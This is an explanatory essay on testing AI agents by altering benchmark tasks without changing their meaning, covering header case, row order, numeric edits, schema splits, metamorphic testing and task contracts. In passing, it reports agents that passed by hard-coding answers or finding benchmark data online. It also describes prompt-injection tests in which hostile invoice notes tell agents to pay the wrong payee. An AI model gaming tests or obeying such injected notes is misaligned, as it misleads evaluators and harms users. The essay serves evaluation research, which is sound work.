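# Testing AI agents with meaning-preserving changes to benchmark tasks: header case, row order, numeric noise and schema variation

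## Changing a test task while keeping its meaning

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools or running code and using the results to choose the next step. Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way to check each answer. They can learn more from a benchmark by running it twice, once as published and once with every task altered in a way that ought not to matter, such as putting a spreadsheet's column headers in capitals or reordering its rows. An agent that solves the original task but fails the altered one may have relied on something irrelevant to the task.

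A language model cannot open files or query databases by itself. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts and tools and feeds the results back to it in a loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. When an agent fails on a capitalised header, the fault may lie in either one, and the score doesn't show which.

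### What a single score leaves open

At the end of a run, a grader compares the agent's answer, or the final state of the files, with what the benchmark's designers specified. It marks the run as a pass or a fail, and the score is the share of runs that pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards most of the information an evaluator needs. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the code or copied the repair from the project's version history. The paper collects similar documented cases, all of which a pass/fail grader counts as passes: agents that returned hard-coded solutions, agents that reproduced a figure by reading a text file when the task was to run the scripts, and web agents that found the benchmark's own dataset online.

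Their remedy is to read the logs, which is often enough to catch copied answers. But logs record what the agent did and are a poor guide to what it would have done if the input had looked slightly different. For example, an agent may read a table's headers and print the right total, and only running the task again with a differently spelled header would show that the change makes the agent fail.

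In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) gave agents questions about Wikipedia passages and planted one extra source in the material. The source had the same form and wording in both versions of the task, but contained the correct answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. The question, model, tools and scoring rule stayed the same. Across three models, success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer in place. Since only the planted answer differed, the gap has to come from it, though they note that the gap combines the help from a right answer with the harm from a wrong one. Testing with meaning-preserving changes uses the same kind of comparison, but the tester varies the form of the task instead of planting a source.

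### A small sales table

Take a table of four sales and the question "What is total North revenue?"

| Region | Revenue |
|---|---|
| North | 120 |
| South | 80 |
| North | 60 |
| South | 100 |

The answer is 120 + 60 = 180. A *perturbation* is a deliberate, recorded change to a task like this one or to its surroundings, and an *operator* is a rule that produces one kind of perturbation. Here are four:

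- Capitalise the headers, so that they read REGION and REVENUE. The answer is still 180.
- Shuffle the rows, for instance into the order North 60, South 100, South 80, North 120. The answer is still 180.
- Change 120 to 121. The answer becomes 181.
- Split the table in two. One table gives each region a key (North is 1, South is 2), and the other lists a region key and a revenue for each sale. The agent now has to join the tables, and the answer is 180 again. This operator changes the *schema*, the way the data are divided into tables, columns and keys.

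Capitalising, shuffling and splitting leave the correct answer unchanged, so they are *answer-preserving changes*. Changing 120 to 121 is an *answer-recomputing change* because it alters the correct answer in a way the tester can calculate. In both cases, the original task and its perturbed version form a *matched pair* when the same agent runs both and the same rule scores both.

Now imagine five agents that all answer 180 on the original table and get there by different routes.

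| How the agent gets its answer | Original | Capitalised headers | Shuffled rows | 121 for 120 | Two tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *180* | *180* | *180* | *181* | *180* |
| Finds the regions, adds the North sales | 180 | 180 | 180 | 181 | 180 |
| Runs code that expects a sales column spelled "Region" | 180 | error | 180 | 181 | error |
| Adds the first and third rows | 180 | 180 | 140 | 181 | 180 |
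| Adds the South sales by mistake | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Repeats a remembered 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

These agents get the same result on the published task, and no single operator distinguishes all of them. The South sales also happen to total 180, so an agent that reads the wrong region passes every answer-preserving change and fails only when the number is altered. The same coincidence can help the agent that adds the first and third rows. If the shuffle had produced the order South 80, North 120, South 100, North 60, that agent would have added the two South sales and passed. The agent that adds the South sales has the same results as the agent that remembers 180, so a pattern of failures doesn't always identify its cause.

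### Three methods that look similar

Answer-preserving changes test whether an agent ignores irrelevant details. Related work tests whether models notice small changes that do alter the answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to test items that typically change the correct label. One item pairs photographs with the sentence that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image, and changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original items, by up to 25%. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that favourable reviews became unfavourable, or the reverse,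 with no unnecessary edits. A neural classifier trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on rewritten ones. Training it on both kinds raised these scores to 81.7% and 92.0%.

Like these edits, an answer-recomputing change alters the correct answer, but it keeps the required procedure the same. With 121 in the table, the agent must still pick out the North rows and add them, whereas an edit in the spirit of a contrast set might ask for the largest North sale instead. Answer-recomputing changes are also easier to automate. Gardner and colleagues wanted experts to write the edits because a program that could reliably flip the label would, in most cases, already have to be able to do the task. Here the task is a sum over four rows, so a short script can compute the new answer whenever a number changes.

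Adversarial search is easy to confuse with an answer-preserving change, because it also leaves the correct answer unchanged. But the search checks the model's outputs and keeps the edits that make it fail, whereas an operator such as "shuffle the rows" applies in the same way whatever the model does. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), which examines agents' reasoning under meaning-preserving changes, makes the same distinction between these changes and perturbations designed to degrade performance. The two kinds of failure rate should be reported separately, because a search shows how badly one model can do, while a fixed operator shows how often an ordinary change of that type makes the agent fail.

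Perturbation tests differ from repeated runs, in which the agent attempts an unchanged task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *consistency*, which is whether an agent behaves the same way under identical conditions, from *robustness*, which is whether its performance holds up when conditions differ. Its examples of meaning-preserving changes to an agent's surroundings include reordered fields in the data a tool returns, different date formats and renamed parameters. A perturbation test needs repeated runs as a control because agents' results vary even when the task stays the same. An agent that solves a task three times in four, for example, will pass one run and fail the next about 19% of the time.

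### From software testing to language models

Software testers began using paired tests because they often had no answer key, or *oracle*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed building new tests from those a program had already passed, which testers usually set aside. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a program that returns two different lengths has a bug, even if nobody knows the correct length.

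One case in the 1998 report closely resembles row shuffling. A program that solves a system of three linear equations has a bug in how it chooses which row to work with. With the equations in their original order, it returns the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3). When the second and third equations are swapped, which cannot affect the solution, the program reports that there is none. Substituting the first answer into the equations would have confirmed that it was correct without revealing the bug. Another test swaps two columns of coefficients, which exchanges two entries in the correct solution. The 1998 report therefore already includes both a change that preserves the answer and one that requires recomputing it.

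The general form is a *metamorphic relation*: if the inputs stand in some relation, the outputs must stand in a corresponding one. Writing $f(x)$ for the answer to input $x$, this is

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

For the sales table, if $x_2$ is $x_1$ with its rows shuffled, then $f(x_2) = f(x_1)$. If $x_2$ is $x_1$ with one North sale increased by 1, then $f(x_2) = f(x_1) + 1$.

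*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language software with a method called CheckList. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the prediction. For example, swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines should not change how favourable the tweet is rated, but Google's commercial sentiment model failed this test 20.8% of the time. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should shift the prediction in a known direction. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet's rating more favourable, and the same model failed this test 34.6% of the time. (CheckList also has *minimum functionality tests*, which use simple examples with known labels instead of comparing paired inputs.) The software dates from 2019, so these rates are of historical interest, but the first two test types correspond closely to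 the two kinds of change in the sales table.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest study so far of metamorphic relations on language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, kept 44 and extracted 191 distinct relations covering 24 language tasks. They then implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. On average, relations failed in 18% of tests, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. In a sample of failures the researchers checked by hand, about 62% were real faults. False alarms came most often from transformations that changed the text too much or too little.

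The 36 relations include "No transformation", in which the model receives the same input again. This relation failed 10% of the time, as did capitalisation, while adding spaces failed 12% of the time and shuffling sentences 14%. The comparison is rough because the mix of tests differs between relations, but it gives little reason to think that capitalisation caused failures beyond those due to the models' ordinary inconsistency.

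The study used datasets with known answers, so it also shows which errors a tester would miss without an answer key. In about 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, because the model made much the same mistake twice. A tester without a key would have missed all of these. In about 11% of tests, the original answer was correct but the relation failed, which is the case a matched pair on an agent benchmark is meant to catch.

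The method can still find faults without an answer key. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a question about glaciers that GPT-4o answered with "unknown". Adding random spaces to the input changed the answer to "cirque". The two answers cannot both be right, and a tester can see that without knowing anything about glaciers.

Agent outputs are hard to compare directly because two successful runs may take different steps and end in differently worded messages. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) instead compares the final state of the system, such as a meeting in the calendar. It pairs two task descriptions if they should produce the same final state, whatever actions lead there. The wider field has grown quickly since late 2022. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic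 testing with language models, including some that test autonomous agents. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) still lists new metamorphic relations for agents as open work.

Tables may suit the method better than prose. Cho and colleagues observe that in ordinary software a relation is exact. For example, squaring a number and squaring its negative must give the same result. In language a relation is closer to a guideline, because a paraphrase can shift the meaning and a misspelling can make a word unrecognisable. Shuffling the rows of a sales table seems much closer to the exact relations found in software.

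### The inference from a drop

Suppose an agent answers 180 on the original table and 140 on the shuffled one, and that across a whole benchmark its score falls by a similar pattern of failures. The conclusion a tester would like to draw is that the agent's success depended, at least in part, on row order, which has nothing to do with total North revenue. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The task is unchanged. The perturbed version asks for the same thing and still contains what the agent needs to find it. (A tester can write down what must stay fixed in a *task contract*.)
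2. The drop exceeds run-to-run variation, the differences in outcome that appear when the same agent repeats the same unchanged task.
3. Only the named feature changed. If the operator is "shuffle the rows", then nothing else about the file, the prompt or the tools is different.
4. A solver that understood the task would be unaffected.

Each premise rules out another explanation of the 140. Without them, the shuffle might have spoiled the question, the agent might have had an unlucky run, the script that shuffled the rows might also have damaged the file, or the new version might be harder even for someone who understood it well. For a change that requires recomputing the answer, "unaffected" means that the solver gives the new correct answer as reliably as it gave the old one.

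Passing these tests also doesn't show that a model behaves correctly everywhere around a test item. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have purely negative predictive power, meaning they can only show that a model departs from the correct behaviour near the item, and that the same holds for input perturbations. The imaginary agent that added up the South sales, for example, passed three of the four changes to the table.

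## Checking that the changed task is still the same task

Before blaming an agent for a drop, a tester has to know that the changed task still asks for the same thing. It is tempting to judge this by the size of the edit. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, give a counterexample. An agent has to pay an invoice to payee A. Replacing A with B alters one field and gives the agent a different job. Disabling the usual payment route looks like a bigger disruption, and it may break the steps that worked last time. But as long as the agent can reach A through another approved route, it still has the same job and only needs a new plan. (*When Tools Fail* (2026) uses this kind of change on purpose, making a tool on the preferred path fail to see whether agents replan.)

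In the sales table, too, changing one digit, from 120 to 121, alters the answer, while splitting the whole file in two does not. Even invisible edits can change what an input means. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of a program that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. The test was written on the assumption that extra spaces at the end of the input make no difference. In some YAML text blocks those spaces change the content, so the test reported a bug that did not exist.

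### What a task contract contains

Shahriyar and colleagues propose writing down what has to stay fixed before any agent runs. They call the result an *executable task contract*, because a program can check a changed task against it. (*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) uses "executable contract" for something else, namely whether a benchmark's tools make the changes they advertise.) Three parts of the contract define the task:

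- the *protected facts* $P_C$, such as the invoice's amount and currency;
- the *protected relations* $R_C$, such as which payee the invoice names;
- the *authorised outcome* $Q_C$, which is what counts as completing the task.

Write $z$ for the original task together with its data and $z'$ for the changed version. The two are the same task under contract $C$ when all three parts match:

$$\text{SameTask}_C(z,z') \iff \big(P_C(z),\,R_C(z)\big)=\big(P_C(z'),\,R_C(z')\big)\ \text{and}\ Q_C(z)\equiv Q_C(z').$$

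The sign $\equiv$ means that both versions accept exactly the same outcomes. The contract also lists the edits it permits and the set of plans it accepts, $\Pi_C$. A changed task is valid if it passes four checks:

1. It is well-formed, with every required field in place.
2. The edit is one that the contract permits.
3. It is the same task, in the sense just defined.
4. It is still feasible, meaning that at least one accepted plan reaches the original outcome when run on the changed version:

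$$F_C(z,z') \equiv \exists \pi \in \Pi_C : \text{Exec}(z',\pi) \models Q_C(z).$$

The last term is $Q_C(z)$ and not $Q_C(z')$, so a changed version cannot pass by relaxing its own goal.

The four checks don't depend on what the agent does. If the changed invoice includes a hostile note with an instruction to pay B, the task still passes all four, even if every agent obeys the note, because the correct payee is still A. The task would fail if the change made B the correct payee.

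### A contract for the sales table

For the question "What is total North revenue?", a contract could contain the following:

- *Protected facts:* the four revenue figures, 120, 80, 60 and 100.
- *Protected relations:* the region that each figure belongs to.
- *Authorised outcome:* the agent answers 180.
- *Permitted edits:* changing the case of the headers, reordering whole rows, and moving the region names into a second table with a key for each.
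- *Accepted plans:* any calculation that picks out the North sales and adds them, with or without a join.

| Change to the task | A check it fails | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Headers in capitals | none | yes |
| Whole rows shuffled | none | yes |
| Region names in a second table | none | yes |
| Region names in a second table that is missing from the files | feasible | no |
| Revenue column sorted by itself | same task | no |
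| Question reworded | permitted edit | no |
| Revenue column deleted | well-formed | no |
| 120 changed to 121 | same task | no |

A shuffling script could easily sort the revenue column by mistake without moving the other columns. All four figures and both region names are still in the table, but the North sales are now 60 and 100, so the correct total is 160. A grader that still uses 180 will mark that answer wrong, and the failure will look like an effect of row order.

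The change in the last row of the table needs a different contract. Shahriyar and colleagues keep the authorised outcome fixed, which suits answer-preserving changes. For an answer-recomputing change, the tester would have to let the figure vary and define the outcome as a rule, such as "the sum of North revenue in the file the agent received".

One change often fails several checks at once. Sorting a single column, for example, also fails the check that the edit is permitted. In Shahriyar and colleagues' main study, the checks overlapped so completely that dropping any one requirement left the set of accepted tests unchanged. They needed a separate test with a wider range of edits to show that each part of a contract can fail on its own.

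### What looser rules let in

Many evaluations use simpler checks than a contract. One common rule accepts any edit that leaves the task well-formed. Another accepts a changed task if its *embedding* is within a threshold distance of the original's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together.

To compare the rules, Shahriyar and colleagues built 64 test tasks in email, payment, calendar and access control, each with a note field that an attacker could edit. Every task came in 28 versions: the original, 13 harmless edits, 10 hostile notes, 2 substitutions that changed the task (such as a payee swap) and 2 deletions that left it malformed. Four models ran all 1,792 versions under two prompts, one of which warned that notes were untrusted, giving 14,336 runs. The researchers then scored the same stored runs under each rule,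 so any difference in scores comes from which versions the rule counts as fair tests. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and well behind the current frontier, which limits what the attack rates show about today's agents but matters less for comparing the rules.

They set each threshold so that 95% of harmless edits on separate development tasks fell within it. Across four embedding models, the thresholds then admitted 75 to 100% of the task-changing substitutions and rejected 24 to 45% of the valid hostile notes. Appending a note to an invoice can move its embedding further than replacing the payee does. Tightening the threshold didn't fix this, since one stricter setting rejected all 640 hostile notes but still admitted 32 of the 128 substitutions.

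A short theorem in the same work gives the condition under which a distance threshold preserves the payee. Let $g(x)$ be the payee in version $x$, and link any two versions whose distance is at most $\varepsilon$. Every linked pair has the same payee if and only if $g$ is constant across each connected group of versions. This holds because if every link preserves the payee, so does every chain of links, and any linked pair lies inside a single group. So if a chain of edits, each within $\varepsilon$, leads from an invoice for A to an invoice for B, at least one edit changes the payee and still passes the threshold. Ordinary embedding models do not rule out such chains.

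These errors changed the scores. With one threshold, the model Mistral-7B appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks. When Shahriyar and colleagues applied the contract as well as the threshold, only 26 tasks had a successful attack. On the other 38, every success that the threshold rule counted came from a version in which the task itself had changed. But 26 understates Mistral's weakness, because the threshold had also rejected 367 of the 640 valid hostile notes. With the contract alone, the count was 48, so the threshold had made two errors in opposite directions that could not be seen from its score of 64.

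A score can also stay the same while the evidence behind it changes. Under another threshold, Qwen2.5 looked vulnerable on all 64 tasks with or without the contract, even though 128 of its 334 successful attack runs had been on changed tasks.

A third shortcut is *replay*, in which the tester saves a solution that worked on the original task and runs it again on the changed version. Shahriyar and colleagues tried this on 96 versions of 16 tasks, each small enough for a program to search every possibility and each with a main route and an approved backup. Replay failed on 32 versions that could still be completed, because the edit had disabled or renamed the main route. It succeeded on 16 versions that accepted an extra recipient and so were no longer the same task. For table tests, rejecting a valid version is the worse error. A saved script that looks for "Region" will crash on "REGION",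 so a tester who used replay to filter tests would discard exactly those that could expose an agent that also depends on the header's exact case.

They also examined AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for hostile instructions hidden in an agent's data. One of the editable text fields in its Slack tasks was a channel's identifier, so editing it changed which channel the agent had to use. Even a valid edit may never reach the agent. The inserted text appeared in the tool messages in only 1,089 of 2,592 hostile runs. Likewise, capitalising a file's headers is a valid change, but it doesn't test the agent if the agent never opens the file.

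### Comparing files, solving again and asking people

Table benchmarks usually combine several other checks. The simplest is a program that compares the files before and after the change. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for data analysis over spreadsheets and CSV files, requires a shuffled table to contain exactly the same rows as the original. It compares each cell's value, type and style, so a change fails if it turns the text "01" into the number 1. When an operator splits a table, the program must be able to rejoin the parts and recover the original string by string. A file comparison would catch the revenue column that a script had sorted separately from the other columns. It can't catch a question that no longer fits the file, because it compares only the files.

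To check that the task is still the same, Shi and colleagues use a second model, which inspects both versions and works out both answers. They call it blind because it does not receive the first model's plan or its account of the edit. But it does receive the operator's rule and the reference answer, and having that answer may make it more likely to reach the same number. Hiding the answer only partly solves this problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, a second attempt with the first answer hidden still gave an answer compatible with the original error 79.0% of the time.

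Solving the task again can also miss an error that leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a faulty script swaps the labels North and South in every row of the sales table. The North sales are now 80 and 100, which still total 180. Every sale is in the wrong region, but a check that compares only the answers will pass the file.

If a model solves each changed task only once, an ordinary slip by the model looks the same as a faulty edit. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) allowed only one attempt per question. It had a commercial model solve maths problems in their original, paraphrased and renumbered forms, expecting the answer to stay the same after paraphrasing and to change with the numbers.

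A model can also judge a change without solving the task. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a verifier model four questions much like those in a contract: whether only the declared component changed, whether the goal is the same, whether some path still reaches the expected outcome, and whether the task still runs. Its instructions rule out any edit that makes a different answer correct. But one of its examples of an "incorrect" user request changes the target branch of a code repository from "main" to "release". Unless something else in the task shows that the user meant "main", this edit changes the correct answer, just as a payee swap does.

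Some evidence suggests that models can make such judgements well. *FaithformBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's judgements with a human's on whether an edit had actually made a step of mathematical reasoning invalid. They agreed 95.9% of the time, and the model was stricter in 7 of the 9 disagreements. But judging a step of mathematical reasoning is a narrower problem than deciding what a user wanted.

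Human audit is the last resort, and its value depends on what the auditors see before they judge. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), three annotators independently compared each sampled variant with its original, without seeing the model reviewers' verdicts or any agent's result. A variant failed if any annotator answered "no" or "unsure". For *TerminalWorld* (2026), which turns recordings of command-line work into tasks, annotators wrote down the recorded user's goal before reading the generated task. They judged 90.7% of 150 tasks faithful, and some of the others presented an intermediate step as the goal. By contrast, the experts who made the final selection for *TrustDABench* read the full construction record before voting, which may have swayed them. They kept about 86% of the candidates.

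Most audits cover only a sample of the variants. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* drew 30 for each benchmark and type of noise. Even if all 30 pass, the true share of bad variants could be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). *RefusalBench* (2025) sampled 180 changes per benchmark, but only one expert judged them, so there is no measure of how often a second expert would have disagreed.

All these methods also assume that the original task is sound. *AgentSuite*, an auditing tool for agent benchmarks, checks for mismatches between a task's request, tools, expected answer and scoring rules. If the original has such a flaw, a faithful perturbation will reproduce it.

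### Hard cases

The answer to "What was the revenue in the first row?" is 120 in the original table and 60 after a shuffle that puts North 60 on top. Row order is part of this task, so a contract has to list it among the protected relations, which makes the shuffle invalid. Shi and colleagues reject such questions for their row shuffle. The dependence on row order is harder to detect in "What was the latest North sale?" The table has no dates, so a reader can only answer by assuming that the rows are in chronological order. A filter that searched for words like "first" and "next" would miss this question.

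Replacing a column name with an apparent synonym can narrow its meaning without anyone noticing. Renaming "Revenue" to "Net revenue" changes the task if the question asks for revenue, because net revenue leaves out returns and discounts. Under Shi and colleagues' coexistence test, two names are not synonyms if they could naturally head separate columns in the same table. "Revenue" and "Net revenue" fail this test, as do "supplier" and "service provider", the example Shi and colleagues give.

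But the same instructions also require the new header to leave open a plausible misreading that would produce a wrong result. This excludes any rename that no careful reader could misunderstand, so the remaining renames are harder than an ordinary sample. They may all be valid, but a failure rate measured on them will probably overstate how often everyday renaming causes failures.

Deleted information is the most awkward case, because the task may be impossible until the agent asks the user one question. Xu and colleagues describe a task about how much value an acquisition adds. The correct calculation is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars, where 17.1 is the buyer's own valuation multiple. The perturbation deletes the 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation. The expected answer stays the same, but an added annotation requires the agent to ask for the missing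 figure. The agent in their example didn't ask and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.

The outcome in the contract has not changed, but feasibility now depends on whether the contract accepts asking for the figure as a plan. If nobody is there to reply, the task is infeasible unless the figure is available elsewhere. Here it also appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, so the agent could have found it without asking. A fair contract would accept either asking for the figure or taking it from the deck.

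When an agent has no user to ask, deleting information can easily make a task unsolvable. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) removed evidence from a tool's output and kept the original answer as the correct one. A human annotator checked 60 cases and could recover the answer, at least in part, in 68.3% of them: all 20 light deletions, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones. They conclude that unrecoverable tasks do not explain the models' failures. That holds for the light deletions, but it is hard to accept for the heavy ones, where seven models together solved only 1 in 48. The annotator saw only the tool's output, while the models also saw the original request, so a few more cases may have been recoverable than the audit suggests. Even so, a failure on a heavy deletion is weak evidence about the agent.

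### Who decides what the task is

The obvious objection to contracts is that somebody has to write them by hand, and that the hard part of the problem lies in writing them. Shahriyar and colleagues largely agree, saying that contracts "do not discover the correct task definition". Contracts depend on a structured description of the task, and they do not establish that two requests mean the same thing or that every human judge would accept the verdict.

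They also measured how much the contract writer's choices matter by judging 192 changed versions of their 16 small tasks under three contracts. The first accepted only the main route and passed 64 versions. The second also accepted the backup route and passed 80. The third, which they wrote badly on purpose, ignored the recipient and passed 128, including 48 that changed or added a recipient. The checks ran on it as smoothly as on the others. Choosing between the first two contracts is a matter of judgement, since some organisations would treat a payment by the backup route as the same job and others would not.

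Open-ended requests are harder to check. Suppose a manager looks at the sales table and asks, "How is North doing?" One reasonable reply is that North brought in 180, half of all revenue. Another is that North's sales fell from 120 to 60, which treats the rows as a sequence. Shuffling the rows leaves the first reply correct but may reverse the second. Whether the shuffle preserves the task depends on whether row order matters, which the manager never specified and no contract can supply. For such cases, Shahriyar and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, training a model to judge, or leaving the decision to people.

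Still, a tester who shuffles a table and keeps the old answer without writing a contract is already assuming that order doesn't matter. A contract only makes that assumption explicit. Contracts for tables may also take less work than they seem to, because much of a contract can be written once for the operator instead of for each task. For instance, Shi and colleagues' rules for a row shuffle apply to every table they shuffle, so the tester only has to check that each task's question fits those rules.

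The experiments are less conclusive than their large percentages suggest. Shahriyar and colleagues wrote both the contracts and the substitutions that the contracts rejected, and they counted a threshold as wrong whenever it disagreed with the contract. Few people would dispute the verdict on a swapped payee, so the errors are real. But the researchers built the cases to show that the shortcuts can fail, and they did not estimate how many tests in published suites would fail a contract.

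## Header case and column names

Testers can alter a column header in at least four ways. These differ in how much of the name's meaning they preserve, but published tests often mix them.

| Change | Example | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case | Revenue → REVENUE | every letter and word |
| Naming convention | net_revenue → netRevenue | every word, with different marks between words |
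| Synonym | Revenue → Turnover | the meaning, if the words are equivalent in this table |
| Abbreviation | Revenue → Rev | part of the word, and the reader has to supply the rest |

Changes of case and naming convention keep every word, so a tester can usually apply them by rule. However, converting names to capitals makes separate columns called "Region" and "region" identical, and it turns netRevenue into NETREVENUE, which hides the break between words. A tester has to judge synonyms and abbreviations for each column, as with the coexistence test that Shi and colleagues apply to synonyms. "Turnover" means revenue in a British company's accounts, but in a staffing table it means the rate at which employees leave. "Rev" might stand for revenue, revision or reviews.

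### How a model receives a header

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The split depends on capital letters. *UniCase* (2020) gives examples from RoBERTa, an early language model whose tokeniser produced different tokens for the same word in lower case, title case and capitals. A tokeniser may therefore split "REVENUE" into several tokens even if "Revenue" is a single token.

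Naming conventions and abbreviations also change how a tokeniser splits a column name. Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, give three names for one database column: vegetation_height, which splits into "veget", "ation" and "_height"; VegHeight, which splits into "V", "eg" and "Height"; and VgHt, which splits into four single letters. *Improving Generalization in Language Model-Based Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2023) dealt with this by rewriting names before tokenisation, for example changing pet_age to "pet _ age".

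A model may still give the same answer when the split differs, since it can learn from its training text that both spellings mean the same thing. But capitals can change the model's attention, the weights that set how much each token contributes when the model processes the others. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found that capitalising a phrase in lower-case text increased the attention it received in every text model they tested that did not reason at length before answering. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and reasoning models were less sensitive. However, the researchers worked with ordinary text and used the answer key to choose which words to capitalise, whereas a row of capitalised headers doesn't single out the right column.

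### Visible and silent failures

The software that handles the data can matter more than the tokens. An agent that analyses a spreadsheet often writes code for pandas, a Python library for tables, which matches column names exactly. Here is the sales question after a tester has capitalised the headers:

```python
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")   # headers: REGION, REVENUE
sales.loc[sales["Region"] == "North", "Revenue"].sum()
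# KeyError: 'Region'
```

The error message includes the missing column's name. An agent that receives it can list the real headers, correct the spelling and reach 180 one step later, but a system with only one attempt at the code cannot.

The same mistake usually does no harm in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Most SQL systems ignore the case of a column name unless the query puts it in quotation marks:

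```sql
-- columns: REGION, REVENUE
SELECT SUM(Revenue) FROM sales WHERE Region = 'North';
-- 180
```

PostgreSQL is a partial exception. It converts unquoted names to lower case, so this query fails there if the tester created the columns with quoted names that contain capital letters.

The case of a stored value is a different matter. Suppose the headers are back to normal, but the regions in the table now read "north" and "south":

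```sql
SELECT SUM(Revenue) FROM sales WHERE Region = 'North';
-- NULL: no rows match
```

SQLite and PostgreSQL compare text exactly by default, so the query finds nothing and reports no error. (MySQL and SQL Server usually ignore case here.) The pandas version returns 0. An alert agent might still find an empty result suspicious. The problem is much harder to notice if only the sale of 60 has a lower-case "north", because the query then returns 120, a plausible total.

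A header can fail silently too if the code supplies a default for missing columns. With capitalised headers, this line finds no "Region" in any row and returns 0:

```python
sum(float(r.get("Revenue", 0)) for r in rows if r.get("Region") == "North")
```

Mismatched values already occur in published benchmarks. Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, checked 106 questions about a bank's database in BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into SQL. Seven had capitalisation problems, including one that asks about "East" and "North", which the database stores in lower case. They found no such problems in 80 questions from four other BIRD databases. They corrected the capitalisation together with other faults, so their results don't show how many failures the capitalisation errors alone caused.

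*LLMSQL* (2025) describes the same fault in WikiSQL, an older benchmark, where one question has "butler CC (ks)" and the reference query has "Butler CC (KS)". It repairs such queries by trying different spellings until the query returns something. Testers should look for these mismatches before perturbing such a benchmark. Putting BIRD's "North" question in lower case, for instance, would fix the task and might raise the score.

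### Measured effects

No published experiment seems to have tested an agent after changing only the letter case of column headers. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*, but they changed the case of the user's question and not the column names, for example turning "In which year were" into "in wHich yEAr weRe". They applied about ten changes to questions, including typos, stray spaces, changes of tense, translation into Chinese, and translation into Chinese and back.

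They tested leading models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in two settings. In one, the model selected the relevant tables and columns and then wrote a query without accessing the database. In the other, it worked as an agent that could explore the database, run queries and revise them. Surface noise such as typos lowered scores more without database access, while rewording lowered them more for the agents. The agents' scores stayed fairly stable under random capitals and stray spaces.

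The comparison is weak evidence that the agents' ability to see and fix their errors explains this, because the first setting used 200 questions from Spider, an older benchmark, and the second used 135 from the much harder Spider 2.0. Both translation changes were also among the most damaging in the first setting, so the difference between noise and rewording is less clear than the overall finding suggests. It is also doubtful that some of the rewordings preserve meaning. The future-tense operator changes a question about which year two causes of accidents "were" the most common into one about which year they "will be", which would probably violate a task contract.

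In a different test, Tu and colleagues kept the question the same but gave the agents extra databases they didn't need. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when the extra databases had names similar to the correct database's name.

The earlier study by Cho and colleagues also suggests that current models read capitals well, since capitalised text caused no more failures than unchanged text. Neither result covers code that matches headers exactly. A direct test could give an agent the same capitalised table twice, once as a file for pandas and once as an SQLite database. If the agent's code uses "Revenue" instead of the exact capitalised header, only pandas will return an error. A drop in scores with pandas alone would point to exact matching in the code, while a drop with both would point to how the model reads the header. The test should also count errors and extra steps, because an agent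 that recovers from an error still gets full marks.

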